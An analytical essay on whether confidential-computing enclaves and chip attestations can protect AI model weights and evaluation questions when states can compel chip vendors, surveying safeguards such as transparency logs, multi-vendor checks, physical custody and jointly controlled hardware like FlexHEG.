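A European developer might rent American machines to serve its customers, or upload a model so that an American institute can test it. The US government has little power over a company with its staff and offices in Europe, and the cloud operator cannot read the enclave's contents. Power over the chip vendor could therefore give the government the developer's model weights, which it had no other legal way to get.

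The loss would also be permanent, because a developer cannot take back a copy of its weights the way an institute can replace leaked questions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that an attacker might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, whereas secretly breaking rules on AI development would take many. A developer that serves customers from hundreds of enclaves releases its decryption key each time it accepts an attestation, so the government needs only one false attestation to obtain the weights.

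Chinese developers have even more reason for caution, because the US government treats them as strategic rivals. Several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models, so those weights don't need an enclave to keep them secret. But a Chinese company with an unpublished frontier model would be unwise to rely on an American attestation, and an American developer would be equally unwise to rely on a Huawei or Hygon enclave in China.

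If a foreign model did well in a test, a government that wanted to keep it off the market could use a fake enclave to report false results that made the model look dangerous. The developer would see that the scores differed from its own and could ask another institute to repeat the test.

An enclave still makes sense for a European company with an ordinary commercial model. The people most likely to steal the model are competitors, criminals and the cloud operator's staff, and a valid attestation is real evidence that the model is protected from them.

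### Allied institutes test a model together

National institutes already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

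The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI, and published the first results from a third in July 2025. The third, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah and colleagues do not list the United States as a participant.

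The models are identified only by letters, and the institutes' hardware is not specified. An enclave would have had little to protect, because most of the tasks came from public datasets. Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests, and the other institutes graded the answers in their own languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, so no institute had to accept a result on the evidence of one machine alone.

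Future tests may involve more secret material. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide to good practice, says evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping questions or answers private. Canada's institute has argued for withholding sensitive datasets, such as those on biological and nuclear hazards. An enclave would let several institutes combine their private questions without showing them to one another.

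American power over the hardware would then matter if each institute kept its questions to itself, because the US government might be able to use a false attestation to read them all. If the US institute took part and already saw every question, a false attestation would reveal nothing more. Allies do spy on each other. In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that American intelligence had targeted the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor. NIST (2026) says that CAISI, the US institute, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as one would expect of a national body.

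Having more institutes check the attestation would not help much, because a report signed with a falsely certified key would pass every institute's check. A joint enclave is also a better target than a single institute's, because one false attestation would expose all the institutes' questions at once. Repeating the test on different vendors' machines would give the institutes more independent evidence about the results, but not more secrecy.

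### The United States and China verify an agreement

Suppose the two governments agreed not to deploy powerful models until they had passed certain safety tests. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but would not want to reveal its own models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the AI chips could supply this proof. A chip would sign a record of the code and data that produced a model, or of the model that produced a test result, and the other government would check the signature.

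This is where the central argument is strongest, because the vendor's home state is now one of the two parties to the agreement:

- If an American data centre uses NVIDIA chips, the US government might get NVIDIA to sign false records, so China cannot rely on them.
- If a Chinese data centre uses NVIDIA chips, China cannot get false records from NVIDIA, and the US has good evidence. But the US might use its power over NVIDIA to copy China's models, so China has a strong reason to refuse.
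- If a Chinese data centre uses Huawei chips, China's models are safer from the US, but the US cannot rely on the records.

Cheating by tampering with chips one at a time would be slow and hard to hide, since training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. But a government with the vendor's signing key could forge thousands of attestation records almost as easily as one.

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for verification through chips, especially between the US and China. They suggest that revoking the vendor's key may let the inspecting state approve a chip's firmware in the vendor's place. The vendor could then no longer install altered firmware, but any weakness already in the silicon would remain. The inspected state would also have to run firmware that its rival had approved.

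They doubt that current AI chips, or the next generation, are secure enough in any case. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that enclaves on AI accelerators need more research before regulators or treaty bodies can use them this way. Neither government could base an agreement on the other's attestations alone, and each would also need inspectors, whistleblowers or devices that both sides had helped design.

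### Would a vendor risk its reputation?

The discovery of a forged attestation would hurt both the vendor, which would lose sales, and the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI hardware and software. Both therefore have good reasons to avoid forgery, which makes premise 2 less likely to hold in practice.

But the expected harm to the vendor depends on the chance of discovery, and a certificate for a single server might never come to light. Crypto AG's customers kept buying rigged machines for decades. A company can also survive exposure, as RSA, Cisco and Juniper did after the public learned of weaknesses or implants in their products. The main alternative for a customer who left Intel because of American law would be AMD, which is subject to the same law.

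A chip vendor's or cloud operator's reputation is a good reason to trust its attestation when the secret is worth little, as in most tests by a European regulator or a group of allies. It is a weaker reason when the enclave holds a rival's frontier weights. It is not enough for an agreement between the US and China, because a government that thought its security was at stake would probably sacrifice a company's reputation.

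### Would ordinary espionage be cheaper?

Model weights and test questions are on ordinary computers before they enter an enclave. An American agency that wanted a safety institute's questions could break into the institute's network or recruit one of its staff. In 2024, researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including using stolen passwords, bribing employees and tampering with supplies. An order to Intel, by contrast, would involve lawyers, perhaps a court fight, and engineers who might reveal the order.

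This is a convincing reason for an institute with ordinary office security, or a small European developer, not to worry much about Intel. The attestation is no better as evidence, but other weaknesses matter more. The reply becomes less convincing as those weaknesses are fixed. If an institute keeps its questions on a computer with no network connection and sends them only to an enclave, the enclave may become the easiest place to read them.

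A government that wants to fake compliance with an agreement has to produce a false record that passes its rival's checks. It cannot do that by stealing the rival's files.

### Is an enclave better than a promise?

Without an enclave, an evaluator that uses the developer's ordinary service has only the developer's promise not to keep or misuse the evaluator's questions. The US government could also order the developer to hand over whatever it received.

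For a European regulator or a group of allied institutes, the best reason to use an enclave is that the developer can no longer read their questions, and the US government can obtain them no more easily than if they had gone directly to the developer. This is true even if the government can always get Intel's signature, but only for questions the evaluator would have sent to the developer anyway. An institute takes a new risk if it sends an enclave biological weapons questions that it would never send to a developer.

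A foreign developer can usually keep its weights on its own machines, so an enclave makes them safer only if the developer would otherwise have rented an ordinary American server.

In an agreement between the US and China, an attestation that one side can forge adds almost nothing to that side's promise. It could do harm if the other government relied on it and cut back on inspections.

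## Safeguards on existing hardware: public logs, several vendors and physical custody

An evaluator can reduce these risks on existing hardware, but no single safeguard covers all six acts that a state could demand of a vendor or cloud operator. Some safeguards stop an act, while others only make it easier to discover.

| Safeguard | Stops | Only exposes | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of permitted software, with reproducible builds | Altered software or firmware that is missing from the log, if the chip reports its fingerprint | Altered versions that someone has logged | False certificates, stolen attestation keys, false answers from a verification service, physical access |
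| Public log of chip certificates | Certificates missing from the log | Logged certificates for chips that do not exist | Copies of keys that already have certificates, altered firmware, known flaws, physical access |
| Same test on two vendors' machines | Nothing | False scores from one machine | Theft of weights and questions |
| Checking attestations oneself | False answers from a verification service | Nothing | The other five acts |
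| Evaluator's own machine | Orders to a cloud operator | Break-ins, if the evaluator seals and watches the machine | Altered firmware and known flaws |
| Proof of the machine's location | False certificates used without the cloud operator's help | Nothing | Orders to both companies, altered firmware, known flaws |
| Contracts and public statements | Nothing | Sometimes, the existence of an order | All six acts |

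### How a public log catches a special version

The best-developed public log of this kind belongs to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the fingerprints of all the code on its servers in an append-only log, from which it cannot remove entries unnoticed. A device encrypts a request for a server only if the fingerprints in the server's attestation match a release in the log.

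Suppose the US government ordered Apple to make a version of its software that copies one user's requests. If Apple left this version out of the public log, the user's device would refuse to connect. If Apple logged it, researchers could see an extra release, and Apple has promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days. A short operation could be over by then, but the software's fingerprint would remain in the log as evidence, and failing to publish the software would look suspicious.

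Outsiders examine the published software. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports that one of the company's researchers earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC.

A log like this usually uses a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single hash represents the whole log, and signs that final hash. Altering any old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy could detect the alteration. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The user combines them with the release's own hash and checks that the result matches the signed one.

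The operator could still show one customer a different log from the one everybody else sees. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that catching this requires other parties, such as readers who compare their copies or independent witnesses. Some systems run the log inside an enclave instead of relying on witnesses, which works against a dishonest operator but not against a state that can compel the enclave's vendor. A Singaporean evaluator would be better off with at least one witness outside the United States.

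PCC also makes it hard to single out a user. An outside company relays each request so that Apple does not see the user's internet address, and the request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user. The device encrypts the request for only a few servers, which Apple's system must choose without knowing who sent it. Someone who controlled one server would therefore get a small, random share of requests.

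A safety institute that arranges a private test with a developer can adopt the public log from Apple's design, but it cannot hide among other users, because it is the only customer on the machine.

### Reproducible builds and published firmware

A log shows that everyone is getting the same software, but the software could still be harmful to everyone. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the logged program. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes three levels of openness:

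1. The company's own reviewers approve each release and put a signed statement in a public log, which an independent party runs. The company cannot later disown the release.
2. Outside reviewers also get the source code, rebuild the program and publish signed findings.
3. The company publishes the source code, so anyone can do the same.

Reviewers at the second and third levels need either a reproducible build or a trusted builder. For a reproducible build, the company has to tell them which compiler, commands and settings it used, because a small difference in any of them can change the fingerprint. If the build isn't reproducible, reviewers can rely on a trusted builder, an outside service that compiles the code and signs a record of how it did so. Google's Oak project runs one on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft. This makes it harder for Google to cheat alone, but both companies are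 American and subject to US law.

Urgent security patches leave little time for outside review, so the framework lets the company release them with a signed promise that a review will follow by a certain date. An evaluator with very sensitive questions could wait for the review.

Chip vendors differ in how much they publish. According to the framework, Intel provides open source code, extensive documentation and reproducible builds for its TDX module, although CENSUS could not find a way to reproduce the module in April 2025. AMD has published source code for its enclave firmware, but without even basic documentation. Amazon paid for an outside audit of its Nitro system, but customers have no technical proof that Amazon runs the design the auditors saw.

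A public log could stop a special build of the TDX module, because Intel's attestation report contains the module's fingerprint and the evaluator could reject any module not in the log. The same method fails for Intel's microcode, which the attestation report identifies only by version number. The framework does not cover hardware.

### Why a log of software misses a false certificate

A log of software would not expose a fake enclave whose key Intel had certified. The forger could copy logged fingerprints into the enclave's report, and the log does not list the keys that belong to real chips.

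Web browsers handle the equivalent problem with a separate log of certificates, called Certificate Transparency. As *RA-WEBs* (2024) explains, browsers such as Chrome trust a certificate only if the authority has disclosed it. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time. Website owners can then watch for certificates they never ordered. Authorities can still issue bad certificates, but not "without getting caught", in the words of *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025).

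Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are not known to publish such a log for their chips. They could, but it would work less well than on the web unless someone could recognise a false entry. A website owner can do so because it knows which certificates it has ordered, but an outsider who saw one more processor certificate among millions could not tell whether the processor existed.

Cloud operators could publish their own lists of installed processors. Evaluators could then reject a chip that appeared in the vendor's log but not in any operator's list. A state with power over both the vendor and an operator could have them falsify both records, but the false entries would stay public.

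Even a complete log would not reveal a copied key. If AMD handed over the seed it keeps for a cloud company, the government could derive a signing key that already has a valid certificate, so no new entry would appear in the log.

Some companies already keep records of genuine hardware for their own use. Microsoft has suppliers upload signed lists of the identities built into server components, and checks each server against a tamper-evident ledger before customers can use it. Apple extended PCC to Google's cloud in June 2026 and, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware it uses there. Apple did not say in the announcement whether outsiders could read the ledger.

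Apple also controls how it certifies its own PCC servers. It takes high-resolution images of the components, seals each server and arms a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate only after these checks. It commissions independent audits of this process and publishes a new report each quarter.

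These checks would make it hard for a rogue employee to certify a fake server. They offer less protection against a legal order, because Apple's management could tell staff to make an exception. The observer or the auditors might notice, but the order might also forbid them to disclose it.

### What a second vendor adds

An evaluator can run the same test on two vendors' machines and accept the scores only if they match. Whether this helps depends on what the evaluator wants to protect.

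Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state attacks with probability 5%, and that a vendor under its control then complies with probability 90%. With one vendor, the risk is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. With two vendors, it is:

| | One state controls both vendors | Two independent states control one vendor each |
|---|---|---|
| False scores that match, so both vendors must fail | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 4.05% | (0.05 × 0.9)² = 0.20% |
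| A leaked secret that both machines see, so one failure is enough | 0.05 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 4.95% | 1 − (1 − 0.045)² = 8.80% |

Adding a second vendor under a different state makes false scores much less likely but nearly doubles the risk of a leak, because two governments now have a chance to read the secret. If both vendors are under the same state, both risks barely change.

The calculation assumes that the vendors decide independently whether to comply, that the two states decide independently whether to attack, and that an attack succeeds whenever the necessary vendors comply. The first assumption is doubtful when one state controls both vendors, since a court ruling against Intel would probably lead AMD to comply too. If the vendors always made the same choice, both figures in that column would be 4.5%, and the second vendor would make no difference. The second assumption fails if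 the states are allies that coordinate their spying.

The 0.20% figure may be too high for false scores, because two states acting separately would also have to invent the same scores. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even honest scores may not match exactly. The evaluator has to allow a small difference, and a forger could hide a small change within it.

The two-vendor check is hard to use on a secret model because the weights have to be on both machines. Hygon, a Chinese vendor, is outside American control, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) used one of its enclaves for experiments. But an American developer is unlikely to upload its weights to a Chinese enclave, and export controls might forbid it. The check is better suited to a model with published weights and a test with public questions, where only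 the accuracy of the results needs protection.

Splitting the secret can reduce the risk of a leak. The simplest way is to send half the questions to each machine. With two independent states, the chance of losing at least half the questions is 8.80%, but the chance of losing them all falls to 0.20%. The average loss remains 4.5% of the questions, as with one machine. The evaluator also can't compare the two machines' scores unless it repeats some questions on both.

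A stronger method splits each number into two random-looking shares. To hide the number 7, the evaluator could give 52 to one machine and 55 to the other. The shares add up to 107, and only the last two digits count. Neither share reveals anything by itself, so the secret leaks only if both vendors fail. The risk of a leak is 4.05% if both vendors are under the same state and 0.20% if they are under different states.

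But the machines have to run the model without joining the shares, using a technique called secure multiparty computation. Each machine can add its own shares, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires the machines to exchange messages. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces, so this is far slower than an ordinary enclave. Joining the shares on one machine would save time, but that machine would then hold the whole secret, and splitting it would no longer protect it.

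Apple's arrangement with Google uses several vendors differently. The servers combine Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators with Google's Titan chip, which helps ensure that the machine starts up correctly, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestations based on keys from at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) interprets this to mean that compromising one vendor is not enough to break the chain of proof.

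Anyone forging a certificate would need a second vendor's signature, but a single vendor could still leak the data. The Intel processor and the NVIDIA accelerator both work on decrypted data, so a backdoor in either could expose it. All these vendors are also American, so a second signature offers little protection against the US government.

### Who checks the attestation and who holds the machine

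The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry body, calls the verification service "the ultimate arbiter" of an enclave's identity and security, and compares a compromised service to a compromised certificate authority. An evaluator can avoid depending on the cloud operator for verification. Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers can replace Microsoft's service with another, and can check reports from Amazon's and Google's AMD enclaves with open-source tools.

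A Singaporean institute could run its own service or use one in a third country, though neither would detect a false certificate on its own. If many evaluators shared a service, it could record every chip it had encountered and warn them about one that first appeared just before a sensitive test. New chips are common, so a warning would justify an investigation but would not prove forgery. Such warnings would not work for Amazon's AMD enclaves, whose reports identify the cloud company instead of the individual chip.

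Owning the machine gives the evaluator more control. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg point out in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* that the owner of a local machine can fill every role, from running the hardware to checking the attestation. The institute would know without an attestation that its questions were going to its own server. No cloud operator would be involved, so the US government could not order one to redirect the questions or let agents into the building.

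Intel and NVIDIA would still supply the firmware, but the institute could disconnect the server once the weights had arrived. Altered firmware could then read the questions but could not send them over a network. The institute would also have to destroy the server's storage before anyone reconnected the machine or took it away. To make interception on delivery harder, it could buy a randomly chosen server from a shop's ordinary stock.

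The developer is worse off, because its weights are now in the evaluator's building. Recent physical attacks on enclaves have needed less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer might accept this risk for a small or old model, but probably not for its best one.

A possible compromise is to keep the server in a locked room in a third country that both sides trust. Each side could add its own seals and cameras, and they could agree that neither may enter alone. The host state's police could still force their way in, but both sides would probably find out.

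### Proof that an enclave is in a named data centre

An attestation identifies a chip but does not show where it is. Flashbots, a research company, warns that someone with a server in an "uncontrolled basement" can produce a valid attestation. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence from the cloud operator.

Their method uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that records what the machine loads at start-up. The cloud operator certifies the TPM's key, just as Intel certifies the processor's key. The verifier sends the same random number to the TPM and the processor, requests a report from each, and checks that the start-up measurements in the two reports match. In the stricter version, the processor's report also includes a fingerprint of the key that signs the TPM's report, which ties the two reports together.

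Rezabek and colleagues built this stricter version on Google's cloud, using entire servers rented to a single customer. On ordinary virtual machines, the operator provides the TPM as software, so the proof depends more on the operator's honesty.

The method is meant to stop people from attacking a chip in a place they control and passing it off as a machine in a reputable data centre. It relies on Intel to issue genuine keys and microcode, and on the cloud company to issue honest certificates and not tamper with its servers. The reason for trusting the cloud company is its reputation, which matters less once the company faces a legal order.

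The proof still makes an attack harder if the US government can compel only one of the companies. A forger with a false Intel certificate would also need a certificate from the cloud operator to pass off a server elsewhere as one of the operator's. If both companies are American, the government can order both certificates. If a French company such as S3NS certified the TPM, the government would also need that company's help or a way to steal its key.

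*TEE Anchor* (2026) offers a similar safeguard, in which the evaluator checks that a machine belongs to an organisation it trusts. Such checks became more important in 2026, when researchers reported a weakness in common ways of linking an attestation to an encrypted connection. They reported that an attacker could relay a genuine enclave's proof while the customer's data goes to another machine (Damore, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*).

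### Contracts and public statements

An evaluator can also ask the vendor and cloud operator to promise by contract to challenge any order to weaken the enclave, and to report it if the law allows. Such a promise is worth having, because Yahoo reportedly chose not to contest the order to search its customers' email. But a contract cannot override a valid order, and the evaluator cannot enforce the promise without knowing that the company has broken it.

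Transparency reports, in which companies publish how many government demands they receive, do little to reveal a single secret order. American companies must report in wide ranges, so one order to certify a fake enclave could go unnoticed among routine demands for email.

Some companies have published a warrant canary, a statement that they have never received a secret order. If the statement disappears, customers can guess that the company has received one. Reddit included a warrant canary in its transparency report for 2014 but left it out of the next report, and its chief executive declined to explain why.

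A canary gives only a vague warning even when it works. Reddit's users could not tell what the government had asked for or whom the request concerned. A company as large as Intel might have to remove its canary because of a routine request for one employee's records, and could never use it again. A company may also remove the statement on a lawyer's advice without having received any request.

The law may limit canaries too. No American court is known to have decided whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a statement that has become false. Since 2015, it has been a crime in Australia to reveal whether a warrant for a journalist's communications records exists, which rules out a canary for those warrants.

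An evaluator would learn more from a narrower statement. Intel could declare every month that it had never certified a key outside a genuine chip, with an executive personally signing the declaration. A missing declaration would suggest that Intel had certified such a key, although a secret order might still require the executive to sign. Contract terms are most useful when the evaluator can check compliance directly, as with a duty to log every chip certificate or to publish the source code of every firmware release.

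## Hardware that no single state controls

With every safeguard on existing hardware, a chip's maker can still certify a key or sign firmware alone. To remove that power, rival states would need hardware that they could all trust without trusting its maker. Such a device would have to meet four conditions:

- Each state can inspect the design.
- Each can confirm that the finished chips match it.
- No single state or company holds the keys that make the device's reports valid.
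- Later tampering leaves signs that each state can detect.

No AI chip is known to meet all four conditions. Proposals exist for each, and nuclear arms inspectors have worked on a smaller version of the problem for decades.

### Keys that nobody holds

Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning key. Bellemare suggests avoiding such copies with a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from slight manufacturing differences between transistors of the same design. The circuit corrects for heat and voltage so that it produces the same key each time the chip starts. The maker cannot predict the key or copy the circuit's behaviour into another chip. Bellemare cautions that the security limits of PUFs need more study. A dishonest maker could also add a circuit that leaks the key, so inspectors would still have to check the chip against its design.

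Even if nobody knows a device's private key, Intel could still make a false attestation possible by certifying a fake key. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that each state that monitors production could publish its own list of the devices' public keys, which third parties could then compare. If an evaluator accepted only keys that appeared on every list, a forger would need a false entry from every state.

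### How arms inspectors handled the same distrust

A disarmament treaty might require a state to prove that an object is a real warhead before dismantling it. Measuring the object's radiation could prove this, but the full data would also reveal how the weapon is built. Researchers have therefore worked since the early 1990s on information barriers, devices that measure the radiation, keep the data inside and display only a pass or a fail.

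In a warhead inspection, the host worries that the device will leak its secrets, while the inspector worries about a hidden switch that makes fake warheads pass. Either worry is fairly easy to address alone, but addressing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. A developer and an evaluator who share an enclave have much the same conflict.

Arms-control researchers developed three main answers:

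- **Joint design.** The two sides develop the device together and document every feature.
- **Random selection.** The host checks several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the visit and takes at least one other home to examine. The host never has to release a device that has measured a warhead, and it cannot know in advance which copy to rig.
- **Simple electronics.** The fewer parts a device has, the fewer places there are to hide something.

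Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, took simplicity furthest. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Others have photographed the processor and rebuilt its circuit transistor by transistor. Its designers also could not plausibly have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead test that nobody had yet imagined. The prototype recorded about 262,000 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorted them into twelve energy bands and compared the totals with those from a reference object. It could detect subtle differences, though the tests used laboratory sources rather than warheads.

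Kütt and Glaser reported that thirty years of research had produced no device that satisfied both host and inspector. Treaty rules could also favor one side. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host stored the inspectors' equipment between visits and could partly disassemble it before a visit.

Random selection would suit a single AI test. The Singaporean institute and the developer could buy ten identical servers, pick one at random for the test and take some of the others apart. A vendor would then struggle to get a special build into the machine they pick. Random selection would not protect against a weakness that all ten servers share, unless inspecting the others revealed it.

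Simple electronics cannot replace the AI accelerator, but a simple chip can guard a complicated one. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502, a 1970s processor, and no processor from that decade could run a modern AI model. However, an American warhead-measuring system took its readings on a computer running Windows XP and used a basic 8-bit microcontroller as the information barrier.

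### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

The most detailed proposal for AI chips also puts a simpler chip in charge of a complicated one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work, usually known as FlexHEG.

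The guarantee processor would have an open design that anyone could audit. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through it. It would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved recipients could read it, and it would sign statements about the accelerator's work, such as which test a model passed. It could also repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations to catch false results.

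The states could then use an accelerator they did not trust. If the NVIDIA chip in Singapore's test had a backdoor, it could still read the questions, but it would have to get them past the guarantee processor to leak them. The protection would be incomplete, because the chip might hide the questions in the model's ordinary answers or in the timing of its messages.

The case protects both chips from physical attack. Sensors monitor a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. When the sensors detect this change, the device erases its keys and, if the owners chose this option, permanently disables the accelerator. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

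Cases like this already protect small cryptographic devices, but accelerators are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under the US standard for such devices. They think a state could probably break into even the best current cases.

### Rules that a group of states controls

FlexHEG would also end the vendor's sole control over firmware. The guarantee processor computes an update's hash, checks the signatures against it, and installs the update only if at least *k* of *n* approved parties have signed.

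If firmware updates required signatures from three of five states, no state could install a backdoor or block a security patch alone. Two rivals without partners cannot get both protections, because either can change the firmware alone if one signature is enough, and either can block a patch if two are required. The threshold also helps only if the signers are independent, so five American companies would not be enough.

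The guarantee processor could also require a new licence every few months and stop the accelerator if none arrived. This would force owners to install updates, but also let the states that issue licences cut an owner off. With five states and a threshold of three, any three could do this by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke, but nobody could patch a security flaw in that version without the owner's cooperation. An evaluator who only needs proof of what ran could use a device that doesn't require licences.

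### Who would design and build the device

The quickest approach is to adapt an existing design after an international review. But reviewers might miss a subtle weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, and suspicious states might insist on a new design in which everyone has to justify each choice. Aarne and Petrie also describe two options for states that cannot work together that closely.

In one design, each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Running a test on two vendors' separate machines nearly doubles the risk of a leak. This design can instead reduce that risk, because the output of a processor that sent out extra data would no longer match the other's. Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. A bloc could also sabotage the machine by making its own processor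 disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority.

In the other option, each bloc builds the protective cases for its rival's chips, so it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that built the processor could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

Each bloc would also post observers in the factory. The factory would send chips to randomly chosen testing sites, customers would receive random devices, and inspectors would take apart perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone rigged *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

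| Rigged devices | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works much better against large-scale cheating on a treaty than against theft from one evaluator, because the theft takes only one rigged device. Random delivery helps the evaluator more than sampling does, because the attacker cannot be sure where the rigged device will go.

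### Checking a chip against its design

Research on hardware security often assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. Rival states would have to suspect the designer too. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would then need to confirm both that the chip matches the design and that the design contains no backdoor.

Inspectors can check the match by stripping a sample chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, and reconstructing the circuit. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. The process is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest exposing a different layer on each of many copies and working on them at once, or scanning only the security circuits. The inspection destroys the sampled chips, so it provides only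 statistical evidence about those still in use.

Some hardware changes may not show up in ordinary images. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an attacker can manipulate hardware below the transistor level. For example, altering the impurities in the silicon can change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. They avoid the problem by using a passive sensor that needs no trusted electronics, but this approach is not an option for running an AI model.

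Reviewers can check the design by trying to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. This is practical for a small security processor but very hard for a whole accelerator. The vendor would also have to disclose trade secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly already taken many leading chip designs, so disclosure may do less harm than it seems. NVIDIA might not be persuaded, since a theft does not give its designs to every competitor.

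Firmware is also hard to verify because the chip measures its own firmware. If the first code to run at start-up is malicious, it can report a false fingerprint, so inspectors may have to examine the memory that stores this code. Inspectors also need the correct fingerprint for comparison, and they cannot take it from a vendor they distrust. The two states could instead produce it together by simulating a correct start-up.

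A designer could also understate a chip's speed. A chip twice as fast as claimed could finish its declared work in half the time and use the rest for secret training. Inspectors could compare the chip with known ones, or work out its speed from the scanned circuit and clock frequency. An understated speed matters for a treaty that limits training, but hardly at all for an evaluator running a single test.

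### Verification without trusted AI chips

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for agreements on large-scale AI, and five of them do not depend on the AI chips' own security:

| Layer | Evidence | What inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | The AI chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The taps and the computers that analyse the samples |
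| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, plus repeats of some of the work | The sensors and a separate set of chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | That enough staff would report a violation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | That staff cannot all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and similar sources | Each state's own agencies |

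The taps and sensors can be much simpler than an accelerator, and both sides could help design them. But taps are useful only if inspectors can read the traffic, and the best versions need redesigned networking equipment. Sensor readings are imprecise enough that inspectors could miss a small violation. States could start using the last three layers soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

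These five layers check how a state has used thousands of chips over several months, but they would not keep an evaluator's questions secret during a test. The most useful part of the proposal for keeping them secret is the trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides physically guard. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers. The other side supervises their use, controls the exits, blocks radio signals and checks what data leaves.

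The Singaporean institute could provide the server for such a cluster while the American developer guarded the room. The developer could then stop anyone from carrying the weights out, which it could not do if the server were in the institute's own building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly concludes that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. But both parties would need staff at the site, and the developer would have to accept having its weights on a machine that someone else runs.

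### Open security chips beside closed processors

Two open designs already cover part of what a guarantee processor would do. OpenTitan, which Google started with several partners in 2019, is a small security chip that can check a machine's firmware before the machine starts. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block of circuitry that a company builds into a chip to measure that chip's firmware and hold its identity. Petrie and colleagues recommend extending designs like these.

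An open security chip lets outsiders examine the circuit that measures the firmware and signs the report. But the main processor's firmware can stay closed, and the vendor still signs that firmware and usually certifies the chip's identity. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would have to confirm that the open part controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

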